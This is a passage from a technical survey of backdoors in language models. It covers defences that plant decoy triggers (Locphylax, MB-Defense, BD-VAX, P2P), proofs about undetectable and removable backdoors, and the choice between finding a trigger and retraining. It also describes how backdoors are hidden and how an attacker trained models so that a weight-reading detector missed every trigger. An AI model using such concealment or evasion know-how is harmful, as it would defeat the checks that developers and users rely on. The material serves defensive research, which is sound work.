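Suppose a model has only three components and that, on texts containing the French trigger, removing the French backdoor changes them by 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, while removing the German one changes them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. The distance between the two removals is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. If removing the Bob backdoor changes the components by 0.1, 0.1 and 0, its distance from the French removal is 0.5 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.8. On these texts, removing the German backdoor therefore has nearly the same effect on the model as removing the French one, while removing the Bob backdoor has a different effect.

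The rank correlation between the distance and the remaining ASR was 0.88 to 0.95 in the Qwen and Llama models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. As the distance shrank, the ASR stayed high at first, then dropped sharply. For the French backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, the successful removals ended at distances below 300.

This is weaker support for a shared mechanism than the correlations suggest. A model that is about to write French has different activations from one that is about to write English, so any training that stops the switch to French should bring the activations closer to those of the model after the French backdoor is removed. The small distance could therefore be a result of the suppression rather than its cause. CASD also compares only the sizes of the changes, so two removals could push a component in opposite directions and still have a distance of zero. And a defender can't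 calculate it for an unknown backdoor, because that requires texts with the attacker's trigger and a model from which the backdoor has already been removed.

### Locphylax: making the attacker's trigger give the planted answer

Locphylax, the method in *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tries to draw the attacker's backdoor together with the planted ones, so that removing the planted ones also removes the attacker's. The defender needs the model's weights and some clean data.

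In their main illustration, a Qwen2.5 model started its answers with "Aha" whenever the prompt contained the trigger "Current year: 2024". The team planted two more triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", and gave both the payload "What can I say". After this training, the attacker's trigger tended to produce "What can I say" too. Lin and colleagues call this overwriting. It was incomplete, so they added a second term to the training objective that pulls the planted triggers together. Let h be the last layer's activations for a prompt with one of the planted triggers, and let each trigger's centre be the average of h over its prompts:

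L_cluster = average of ‖h − own centre‖² + average of ‖h − other trigger's centre‖²

L_total = L_answers + α × L_cluster

The first loss trains the model to answer clean prompts normally and to produce the planted payload after the planted triggers. The factor α is a power of ten that brings the two losses to a similar size. For example, if the losses start at 2.5 and 400, α is 0.01. Lin and colleagues expect the tighter cluster to capture more of the attacker's triggered prompts.

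The defender then fine-tunes the model to answer normally on both clean prompts and prompts with the planted triggers. If the attacker's trigger now produces "What can I say" through the same mechanism as the planted ones, training the model to ignore the planted triggers should also make it ignore the attacker's.

Plots show that the activations for the old and new triggers are scattered in the middle layers but close together in the last one. That closeness is partly inevitable because the last layer's activations determine the next token, so prompts that lead to the same first word will usually have similar activations there, however the model produced that word.

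Better evidence that the attacker's trigger and the planted ones share a route through the model comes from tests in which the team disabled single attention heads by making them attend equally to all earlier tokens. Before the planting, the attacker's trigger depended most on layer 18, where disabling a head cut its success rate by 40% on average. Afterwards, it and the planted triggers all depended most on layer 4, where disabling a head cut the attacker's success rate by 94%. The most important layers also changed in a second model with a different attack. Planting new triggers evidently changed how the model processed the old one.

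Locphylax reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) to 4.41% across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three triggers (a word, a phrase and a passage from Shakespeare), but the payload was always the harmless "Aha" in front of a judgement about a film review. Ordinary fine-tuning left average ASRs of 41% to 90% on the same models. Locphylax also reduced the ASR to between 0% and 8.25% for backdoors that attackers had inserted through human feedback or by editing the weights.

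Two further tests used harder backdoors. When the payload was a refusal followed by a harmful answer, Locphylax reduced the ASR to zero in two models. With only 26 test samples, the true rate could still be as high as about 11% (at 95% confidence). Two other methods also reached zero in one of the models. When the trigger was a sentence structure, the ASR was still 23% after the repair.

### MB-Defense: planting triggers in the poisoned data

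Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, plant their triggers earlier. Their method, MB-Defense, suits a developer who is about to fine-tune a model on data that may contain poison, since the planted examples go into the same dataset. The developer picks four short triggers, such as "mn" and "bb", and pairs each with a string of unrelated words, such as "Bitter climb window scatter hum softly iron" for "bb". The developer puts each trigger into 1% of the examples, then trains the model on the whole dataset, including anything the attacker put there.

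The developer then takes 128 clean examples, few enough to check by hand, and makes copies with the planted triggers. If y is the normal answer to a prompt x, x_d the prompt with a planted trigger and y_d the planted payload, this second round of training minimises:

L = − log Q(y | x) − λ × log σ(Q(y | x_d) / Q(y_d | x_d))

Q is the model's probability for an answer, λ is 0.1, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The first term preserves ordinary answers, while the second rewards the model for preferring the normal answer to the planted payload. Suppose that after a planted trigger, the model gives the normal answer a probability of 0.2 and the payload 0.6. Their ratio is 0.33, and −log σ is 0.54. If training swaps the two probabilities, the ratio becomes 3 and −log σ falls to 0.05.

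Kim and Lee tested four kinds of attacker's trigger: the rare word "cf", a sentence structure, an inserted sentence about a 3D film, and the writing style of GPT-4o. The payload was either an insulting answer or a refusal. In Llama-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, MB-Defense reduced attack success rates from between 36% and 96% to less than 4% for all 16 combinations of model, trigger and payload. It also worked on a trigger that could occur in an ordinary prompt, "As my personal assistant". After the defense, Qwen3-8B followed 77% to 89% of clean instructions correctly, compared with 90% for a version trained on unpoisoned data.

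The planted and unknown backdoors did mix. Before the second round of training, every planted trigger sometimes produced the attacker's refusal, and the attacker's trigger occasionally produced the planted strings of words. Kim and Lee also measured how much of a planted trigger's effect on the last layer's activations lay along the two main directions of the attacker's effect. The average was 30% for insults and 38% for refusals, compared with about 0.1% or less for random directions.

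A stricter comparison weakens this second result. Replacing "cf" with "zxfv", a meaningless string that nobody had planted, gave a 47% overlap with the attacker's effect in the insult model, slightly more than the planted triggers' 43%. Either the model had come to treat any odd string as a trigger, or the measure partly detects oddness instead of a backdoor. Planted sentence structures and writing styles did overlap more with the attacker's effect than the ordinary paraphrases used for comparison.

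### Too few planted triggers, and too many

The number of planted triggers mattered a great deal. The table shows the attack success rates (ASRs) for insulting answers in Qwen3-1.7B, starting with the poisoned model without any defence.

| Planted triggers | Rare word | Sentence structure | Inserted sentence | GPT-4o's style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 43.6% | 95.9% | 94.0% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
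| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 78.9% | 81.7% | 97.2% | 38.5% |

With one planted trigger, the defence more than doubled the success rate of the sentence-structure backdoor. With six, it made the rare-word backdoor about ten times as effective as in the undefended model. Kim and Lee suspect that a model exposed to too many planted pairs learns a general rule to give a special response to anything strange in a prompt. The same tendency to generalise may also be why the backdoors merge, in which case the method depends on the model generalising enough but not too much.

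Kim and Lee could choose to plant four triggers because they had the attacker's trigger and could measure the result. A defender facing a real attack would have to trust that four is also right for a different model, dataset and attack. The defender could keep one planted trigger out of the second round of training and test it afterwards. This might reveal the failure with six triggers, because the model seems to have become sensitive to odd patterns in general. It's less clear that it would reveal the failure with one trigger, where three of the four attacks were almost completely gone.

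Removal worked less well when Kim and Lee used ordinary sentences such as "The cat is chasing the mouse" as the planted payload instead of random words. The attack success rate in Llama-2-7B remained as high as 80%, and the model followed fewer clean instructions. They reason that ordinary sentences resemble normal answers, so training against them also suppresses normal writing.

Unlike most tests of these methods, this one checked whether the model gives good answers when the attacker's trigger is present. With four planted triggers, Qwen3-1.7B correctly followed 69% to 79% of triggered instructions and 76% to 79% of clean ones. It therefore behaved almost normally under every trigger except the sentence-structure one, which had the lowest score. Some of that gap may arise because rewriting an instruction to add this trigger can garble it.

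### BD-VAX: using planted backdoors to find what to reset

In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (ICLR, 2026), Li and Kim plant backdoors in copies of the suspect model to find the parts that backdoors tend to use. They call the method BD-VAX on their project website, and it is one of the methods in the NEEDLE comparison.

Li and Kim first looked for where a backdoor is stored in Llama-2-7B-Chat by undoing parts of the poisoned training. Undoing the changes to the attention heads left the backdoor working, while undoing the changes to the MLPs removed it. The backdoor was spread across many layers, since it survived unless they undid the MLP changes in at least 12 consecutive layers. It also survived when they shuffled the changes between layers. They conclude that the MLPs store the link from trigger to payload and that attention mainly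 amplifies the trigger's signal.

BD-VAX then makes six pairs of models from the suspect one. Both members of a pair get the same clean examples, but one also gets examples with a planted trigger and payload. Subtracting the weights of the clean member from those of the poisoned member gives Δ, an estimate of what the planted backdoor changed. Whatever the attacker left in the suspect model is in both members and largely cancels, which is why the method needs no clean reference. The triggers, payloads and clean examples differ from pair to pair. Each MLP channel j (one of the units inside an MLP) gets a score:

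s_j = average length of Δ_j + 0.01 × average alignment between pairs

The alignment of two changes is their cosine similarity, or zero if that is negative. Suppose two pairs each change one channel by (0.03, 0.04). The average length is 0.05 and the alignment is 1, so the score is 0.06. If they change another channel by (0.05, 0) and (−0.05, 0), the average length is still 0.05, but the alignment is zero, so the score is 0.05. The first channel's higher score suggests that backdoors are more likely to share it.

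Finally, the defender resets the suspect model's highest-scoring channels (3% in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 8% in the 13-billion-parameter version) to random values and fine-tunes the model on about 200 clean examples. If the backdoor is in a small add-on to the model, the defender sets parts of the add-on to zero instead.

For backdoors that change the tone of answers, BD-VAX reduced the average ASR across five attacks from 28% to 2% in the smaller model and from 52% to 3% in the larger, though some of these backdoors had hardly worked to begin with. For refusal backdoors, the average fell from 82% to 7% in the smaller model, but only from 85% to 26% in the larger. Resetting parts of the add-on worked better in the larger model, leaving 13%. CROW left 51% and 68% respectively on the same refusal backdoors. But BD-VAX did considerably worse in the later comparison with NEEDLE.

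Tests of BD-VAX cast doubt on the idea behind it. Li and Kim compare the method to a vaccine that exposes the features shared by several variants of a virus, and the alignment term is meant to find those shared features. But scoring channels by the length of the change alone reduced the ASR of a refusal backdoor to 10.3%, against 10.7% with the full score, while alignment alone left it at 77%. The alignment term raised benchmark accuracy by about half a percentage point but did not improve removal. Planting more backdoors did improve it, with the ASR falling from 41% with one pair to 10.7% with six, so averaging over different backdoors is useful even if their changes need not align.

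*Plato's Form* (2026) describes a related method, ProtoPurify, which uses a collection of clean and backdoored model pairs to build a typical "backdoor direction". It then suppresses only the parts of the suspect model's changes that align with that direction. A model that never had a backdoor should have few such changes, so the repair should do it little damage. This is useful to a defender who repairs every downloaded model without first checking it for a backdoor.

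### Leaving the planted trigger in place

A planted trigger can also protect a model if it is left in place. *P2P* (2025), short for "poison-to-poison", adds harmless triggers to a small part of the training data and pairs them with alternative labels. When the model is in use, the defender puts the harmless trigger into the prompt, which restricts the model to the alternative labels.

Suppose a model sorts reviews into "positive" and "negative", and an attacker's trigger makes it answer "positive". The defender could train in a second trigger that makes the model answer "A" or "B" instead, and add that trigger to every review. The model would then no longer give the attacker's answer. P2P reports large reductions in attack success rate with little loss of performance, but the attacker's backdoor may still work when the defender's trigger is missing. It is also harder to see what could replace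 the usual answer when that answer is an essay or a program.

### How similar the backdoors have to be

Nobody has established how similar a planted backdoor must be to an unknown one, and the results on payloads conflict. Backdoors that output a fixed sentence mostly survived when Bouger and colleagues removed other kinds, which suggests that the defender should plant at least one. Locphylax plants one, and its fixed sentence displaced payloads as different as "Aha", harmful answers and wrong labels. But in MB-Defense, planting fixed sentences in ordinary English failed, while planting random words worked. The methods differ in when they plant the triggers and how they train against them, so it's unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

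The evidence on triggers is more consistent. Planted words and phrases are least reliable against a trigger that is a sentence structure. That trigger kept an ASR of 23% after Locphylax and 99% after MB-Defense with a single planted word. In a small test, Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger for positive tone with a row of ten owl emojis. Removing this backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on the emoji one. Bouger and colleagues point out that the two backdoors were a poor pair for the test, because the letter-case backdoors affected the French one more strongly to begin with.

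Backdoors whose payload appears only in one kind of task may be the hardest to remove. OSFT failed to remove the secret-key backdoors even with the attacker's real trigger, because its training prompts didn't ask for code. Training with a planted trigger on general-purpose prompts is unlikely to work better. The defender could plant triggers in coding tasks, requests for advice and whatever else the model will be used for, but the results with six triggers show that variety also carries risks.

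If the attacker's payload is unlike anything the defender planted, the model will probably pass every test on the planted triggers and still respond to the attacker's trigger. Even a successful removal may not last. Bouger and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and Kim and Lee do not report training their repaired models further to see whether the backdoors return, as the sleeper agents' backdoor did after pirate training.

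## What has been proved about detecting and removing backdoors

Experiments can show that a defence worked on the backdoors tested, but an attacker may use a different one. A proof can cover every attack of a certain kind, or rule out every efficient defence, as long as its assumptions hold. The best-known proof, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), shows that whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find. Later theorems give conditions under which a defender can remove such a backdoor without finding it, or recognise the trigger when it appears in an input. Nearly all of this work concerns classifiers, which turn an input into a single label or number, rather than models that write text.

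### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can turn any rejection into an approval by making tiny changes to the application, for example in the last digits of the requested amount.

Let h be a model from the honest training procedure and h̃ a model from the attacker's procedure. A test T examines a model and outputs 1 if it finds the model suspicious. The two kinds of model are computationally indistinguishable if, for every test that runs in polynomial time:

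|Pr[T(h̃) = 1] − Pr[T(h) = 1]| is negligible

Polynomial time means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its cube. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than 1 divided by any such power as the attacker uses longer keys. A test that flags 5% of clean models would therefore flag almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones, so a flag would be essentially no evidence of a backdoor.

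The strength of the guarantee depends on whether T is a black-box test, which can only send the model inputs and examine its outputs, or a white-box test, which can also examine the weights. A backdoor that withstands every efficient white-box test is much better hidden than one that withstands only black-box tests.

### A backdoor locked by a digital signature

The black-box construction works for any classifier. It uses a digital signature scheme, in which the holder of a secret key signs messages and anyone can check the signatures with a public key. Nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge a signature. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

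The attacker adds a signature check to the classifier. It treats one part of the input as a message m and the rest as a possible signature σ:

h̃(m, σ) = the attacker's label if σ is a valid signature of m, and h(m, σ) otherwise

Without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the backdoored model h̃ differs from the original model h, even with access to the weights. A defender who reads the weights might still notice the signature check, because the construction doesn't hide it, so a model can be recognisably backdoored even though its triggers can't feasibly be found. Blocking known triggers doesn't help either, because each signature is valid for only one message and the attacker can sign another.

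Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also proved that an attacker can make any neural network immune to fine-tuning by gradient descent. The attacker rebuilds the network with one more layer and enough redundancy that changing any single weight leaves its output the same. The gradient is then zero on any training data, so training never changes the weights. A defender would surely notice this, because the model couldn't learn anything new either.

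### A backdoor hidden in random numbers

The white-box construction is much narrower. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with a single hidden layer:

h(x) = sign of the sum over i of wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The numbers gᵢ and bᵢ are random and stay fixed, so training sets only the weights wᵢ. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure exactly and uses the agreed data, but takes the random numbers from a rigged source. These numbers look ordinary, but there is a secret list of numbers k for which every gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. A sum of 0.4 becomes about −0.4, so the label flips.

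Telling the rigged numbers from genuine ones is a problem called continuous learning with errors. It is at least as hard as finding approximately short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers relies on the difficulty of such lattice problems. A similar construction, for neural networks built from a different standard unit, relies on the difficulty of the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph. Both backdoors stay hidden even if the defender has the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

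These backdoors have weaknesses that the signature backdoor lacks. Anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker changes it can subtract the two to get k, then use it to flip the model's output on any input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also left open whether these backdoors can survive further training. A customer could prevent the attack by supplying the random numbers and demanding a proof that the company used them, although such proofs take considerably more work than the training itself.

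A clean scan can't prove that a model from an untrusted trainer has no backdoor, but this doesn't mean that real backdoors are usually undetectable. Microsoft's scanner found most of the backdoors in its tests, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues expect that backdoors made by poisoning data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable.

### Whether the assumptions still hold

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Aaronson noted in *Podcast about the Topic* (2026). The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables n, as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true. One might worry that the refutation also undermines the undetectable backdoors, since they too rely on certain problems being hard.

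It doesn't, because one-way functions, lattice problems and planted clique only have to resist polynomial-time algorithms. An algorithm that solved 3-SAT in 2^(n/log n) steps would refute the hypothesis but still be far too slow to break them. Researchers have long known an algorithm for planted clique that takes roughly n^(log n) steps, and the usual assumption is only that nothing much faster exists. Translating a lattice problem into 3-SAT also adds variables. If a lattice in n dimensions became a formula with n² variables, the new algorithm could well be slower than existing lattice algorithms.

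A proof that P equals NP would break all of these assumptions, but that question is still open. The recent proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard some optimisation problems are to solve approximately, gives no method of attack. A more direct threat was a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems, claimed in 2026. According to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry showed in August that the algorithm itself cannot work, so repairing its analysis would not fix it.

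### What poisoned data cannot hide

Both constructions require the attacker to control the model or its random numbers. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison the data cannot achieve the same kind of secrecy.

Let V be the attacker's rule, with V(x) = 1 if x contains a trigger and 0 otherwise. The poisoned training data pairs an input x with the payload only when V(x) = 1. If the trained model then produces the payload on new triggers and on nothing else, the training procedure has learned V. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn V equally well. The attacker can't prevent this by choosing a rule that is too hard to learn, because the poisoning would then fail.

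Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1023. Under an easy rule, the list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models told new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93%. A harder rule multiplied every number by a secret weight, added the results and checked the remainder after division by 1,024. Under this rule, the attacker's and defender's models were both about 50% accurate, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples, but the backdoor didn't work on new triggers.

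The theorem is useful to a developer who still has the poisoned data, but much less useful to someone who has downloaded a model, because it assumes that the defender already has many examples of triggers. In a further experiment, Kaneko used an existing search method to propose likely triggers and labelled them by the model's response. When a trigger consisted of one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. When it consisted of ten strings that all had to appear, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

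The proof also doesn't apply if the attacker edits the weights directly. Kaneko points to a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that builds cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Someone who downloads a finished model can't tell whether its maker edited the weights this way or only trained them.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

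Even if a backdoor can't be detected, a defender can still try to remove it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that backdoors can be removed without being detected for some kinds of task. Their idea comes from random self-reducibility. A problem has this property if the answer to any one question can be worked out from the answers to random questions.

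They illustrate it with a program P that adds and subtracts numbers, starting again from zero when it reaches some limit n. P gives wrong answers for 15% of its inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, the defender picks a random number u and calls P three times:

C(x + y) = P( P(x + u) + P(y − u) )

The two u's cancel, so the result is correct whenever all three calls are correct. For example, if the limit is one million, x is 700,000 and y is 500,000, the correct answer is 200,000. If u is 600,000, the inner calls should return 300,000 and 900,000, which again add up to 200,000.

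All three calls are right about 0.85³ = 61% of the time. The defender repeats the calculation with new values of u and takes the most common answer. With 101 repetitions, the majority is wrong about 1% of the time, and with 501 repetitions, less than once in a million. If an attacker had made P give a false answer for 700,000 + 500,000, calling P directly on that sum would return the false answer every time, but C would hardly ever call P on that sum.

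This simple version works because the errors are scattered. An attacker could instead corrupt every sum that begins with 700,000, which is one in a million sums, and the first call would always be wrong. In their theorems, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues choose the questions so that each one, taken alone, looks like a random input. The attacker can't corrupt many such inputs without making the model noticeably inaccurate.

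The method also differs in this way from randomised smoothing, which averages a model's answers over small random changes to an input. Smoothing fails if the attacker corrupts the whole neighbourhood of one chosen input, and such corruption barely affects the model's overall accuracy.

### The definition of secure mitigation

A mitigator is an algorithm that can query the suspect model f̃ and may also draw correctly labelled examples from D, the distribution of real inputs and labels. It produces a new model g. The mitigator is secure if, for every f̃ whose error rate is at most ε₀, including one that an attacker has designed, two conditions hold:

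Security: the distribution of g is negligibly far from a fixed distribution G_D

Accuracy: the error rate of g is at most ε₁, except with negligible probability

G_D may depend on the task, but not on f̃. Whichever sufficiently accurate model the attacker chooses, clean or backdoored, g is therefore practically the same. This is a stronger guarantee than a low attack success rate, because it covers every payload and trigger. But g only has to be accurate on average, so it may still be wrong on the input the attacker cares about.

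The defender can check the error rate of f̃ with a modest number of labelled examples, but must assume that the task has a suitable structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved results for three kinds of task.

A function is Fourier-heavy if it is a sum of a few large terms. Each input is a list of values that are +1 or −1, each term is a coefficient times a product of some of those values, and every nonzero coefficient is at least τ in size. The mitigator queries f̃ to find out which terms are large, then discards their coefficients and estimates them again from correctly labelled examples. If τ is 0.3, the theorem allows an average squared error of up to (τ/6)² = 0.0025, which can shift any coefficient by at most 0.1. In f̃, terms that belong in the function therefore still have coefficients of at least 0.2 in size, and all other terms have coefficients of at most 0.1, so the attacker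 can neither hide a term nor add one. The functions covered include small decision trees.

For near-linear functions, the mitigator corrects the model's answer to one input x* at a time rather than cleaning the whole model. It queries f̃ at two random points on a line with x*, extrapolates from the two outputs to x*, and takes the median of many such estimates. It needs no labelled examples, but small errors at the two points grow under extrapolation. With 1,000 input variables, guaranteeing an answer within 1 unit requires f̃ to be accurate to within 1/20,000 of a unit on most inputs. The attacker can still choose the answer within that 1-unit margin. A refined version removes any systematic bias if the noise in the true labels is harmless.

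The method for near-polynomial functions uses more points on the line, and errors grow far more. For a polynomial of degree d in n variables, they can grow by a factor of roughly (nd²)^d, ignoring a constant. With ten variables and degree three, this factor is 729,000.

These restrictions can't simply be dropped, because if the correct labels follow no pattern, querying f̃ gives no more information than collecting the same number of labelled examples, and the defender might as well train a new model. The theorems show that removal doesn't logically require detection. They aren't evidence for the practical methods that train against simulated triggers, which don't use this mechanism and have no comparable guarantee.

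### Judging one input at a time

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier job than judging a whole model. The defender receives a function together with one input and has to decide whether that input is the trigger. The problem takes the form of a game about a class of functions F that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs D and an original function f from F.
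2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give the opposite answer to f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender can read the whole function they receive and use it to label as many random inputs as needed. If that function is backdoored, they don't get labels from the original function.

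The trigger must be chosen at random after the attacker has chosen f. Otherwise, the attacker could start with a function that already has an odd exception at x* and "backdoor" it by moving the exception somewhere else. In both cases the defender would see a function with one exception, and could only guess whether it had been backdoored.

For a defender with unlimited computing time, the best achievable probability of winning is:

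max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d × ε))

Here d is the VC dimension of F, the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. For rules of the form "answer 1 if the number is above some threshold", d is 1, because no such rule can answer 1 for a small number and 0 for a larger one. Θ means the formula is exact up to a constant factor.

To win, the defender learns the function again from a small random sample labeled by the suspect function, then checks the new function's prediction for the given input. After repeating this many times with new samples, the defender raises the alarm if most predictions differ from the suspect function's output. If the samples have about 1/(5ε) inputs, each has at most a one-in-five chance of containing an input that the attacker altered, so most of the new functions are learned from samples with no trace of the backdoor. A known learning method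 has an error rate of at most d/m when it learns from m − 1 examples. The proof uses this to show that the overall failure rate is below 3d/m, which is less than 15dε.

No defense can keep the attacker's chance of winning much below that. Suppose there are d − 1 rare inputs, each with probability ε, on which functions in F can give any combination of answers. If the trigger is one of these inputs, the attacker flips the answer on it, and the answers on the others don't reveal the original. The defender can then only guess, so the defender's chance of winning is at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2.

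When the VC dimension d is 101 and the backdoor changes a fraction ε = 0.00001 of inputs, the best defender wins between 98.5% and 99.95% of the time. If ε rises to 0.001, the lower bound falls to 50%, which is what guessing achieves, and the upper bound falls to 95%. A neural network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of weights. If d were one billion, the lower bound would exceed 50% only if the backdoor changed fewer than one input in 30 billion.

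### When the defender has limited time

The general strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues proved that if functions in F can be learned efficiently, an efficient defender can also detect the trigger, provided that ε is small enough. Defence can be faster than learning, as it is for decision trees. Each input to a decision tree follows a path of yes-or-no questions to a leaf, and a rare exception needs a long path. For a tree with 1,000 leaves and random inputs, the defender can reject any input whose path has 17 or more different questions. At most 1% of ordinary inputs have paths that long, but a trigger usually does if the backdoor changes less than one input in ten billion.

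No such shortcut exists for polynomial-size circuits, which can represent almost any practical computation. The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs that behave the same. The original circuit computes answers that look random to anyone without a key. After x* is drawn at random, the attacker makes a "punctured" key that can compute every answer except the one for x*. The backdoored circuit contains this key and a wrong answer for x*, and the attacker obfuscates both circuits.

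An efficient defender can't do meaningfully better than guessing at random, because the correct answer for x* looks like a random bit. With unlimited time, the defender would almost always win, because only one input has changed. A defender with the original key could also detect the backdoor easily.

This rules out an efficient detector that works for every possible program. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces anything so well hidden. Christiano and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce their construction, but they think a trained model could be obfuscated in a looser sense.

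### Why none of the theorems certifies a language model

The results don't contradict one another, because they give attackers and defenders different powers.

| Work | Who picks the trigger | Who picks the data distribution | What the defender has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | Attacker, for any input | The task | Queries only, or the weights and training data |
| Kaneko | Attacker, through a secret rule | Attacker | The weights and labelled examples of triggers |
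| Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues | Attacker | The task | Queries and, for some methods, correctly labelled examples |
| Christiano and colleagues | Chance | Attacker | The full function and one input to judge |

A certificate for a language model would have to guarantee normal answers to every triggered prompt. Secure mitigation comes closest, but its theorems assume that inputs are spread evenly over a simple mathematical space and that labels closely follow one of three simple formulas. Prompts are not spread evenly over all possible strings, and nobody has shown that good answers to them follow any of these formulas. A prompt can also have many good answers, so it isn't obvious what the fixed distribution of clean models should be.

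The defendability theorem needs no such formula, but it assumes the trigger is chosen at random, whereas a real attacker chooses it deliberately. Retraining a large language model on many small samples would also be extremely expensive, and the samples might be too small to produce a competent model. Christiano and colleagues see more promise in defences that, like the one for decision trees, examine how a model arrives at its answer to the prompt it is given, but they had few examples and none for a language model.

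## Choosing between identification and behavioural training

No theorem guarantees that a language model is free of backdoors, so a defender has to choose between identification and behavioural training based on experimental evidence and the harm each kind of mistake would do. A search can miss a backdoor or flag a clean model. Retraining can damage a clean model, or leave a backdoor in place when the defender believes it has been removed.

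### What finding the backdoor makes possible

Finding a backdoor can reveal the source of the poisoning. A developer who has even one prompt that sets off the payload can use tracing methods to look for the training examples responsible. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test on 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 5% of them poisoned with the trigger "TY". Starting from prompts that set off the backdoor, the best method identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) presents a similar tool for code, which traces a malicious completion back to the snippets that probably caused it.

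Tracing the poisoned data to its source may reveal the attacker. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a company can dismiss an employee it catches tampering with a model, and prosecutors can charge them, which makes a second attempt much harder and deters others. It acknowledges that this works less well against a foreign intelligence service. Retraining has no such effect, because it leaves the attacker unidentified and free to poison the next model.

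Knowing the trigger also helps with damage already done. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, imagine a sabotaged coding agent that writes vulnerable software for nine months before anyone notices. Its users then have to suspect every system they updated in that time. If they knew the trigger, they could search their records for it and start with the affected code. Repairing the agent would not fix the software it had already written.

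Identifying a backdoor gives the defender a reason to reject the model, or the information needed to repair it precisely. Shen and colleagues trained models to report their own triggers, and propose using the reported triggers for both detection and repair.

However, these benefits come only when the search succeeds. Tracing requires the training data, which the defender may not have. Searches also fail against attackers who prepare for them. Khilar's weight-reading method identified a correct trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When Khilar trained backdoored models with a penalty on the statistic the method computes, the method found none of the triggers, although the backdoors still worked every time. Khilar trained only two models at each penalty strength, but the penalty did not reduce their accuracy. In principle, an attacker who controls training can plant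 a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

Even a successful search may not show what to repair. In another of Khilar's experiments, restoring the original values of all the weights that the method reads left the attack success rate (ASR) at 97%. The method had found a trace of the trigger, but not the mechanism that produced the payload.

### What retraining offers, and what it costs

Defenders can use behavioural training without first deciding whether the model has a backdoor, which is its main advantage when a search finds nothing. It may also work against several backdoors at once, because removing one sometimes disables others that nobody was looking for. With identification, a defender who finds one trigger learns little about whether there is a second.

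The drawback is that clean models get the treatment too. Hughes and colleagues tested pruning, another treatment that requires no trigger, on their backdoored models. Removing half of the attention heads or half of the MLP layers cut the average ASR of backdoors against refusals from about 21% to between 7% and 10%, but the models kept only about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. For backdoors that make answers gloomy, removing 90% of the components reduced the knowledge score to the level of guessing and raised the ASR from 46% to between 61% and 81%. Retraining usually does less damage, and some repairs leave average benchmark scores almost unchanged. A defender can measure the damage before deciding whether to keep the repaired model.

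It is harder to measure whether the treatment worked. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, studied backdoors in LoRA adapters, small add-ons that people share to customise a public model. They compared each adapter's response to prompts with and without an ordinary polite ending such as "thank you", then deleted the main direction of the difference from the adapter's weights. This reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to zero without requiring knowledge of the trigger.

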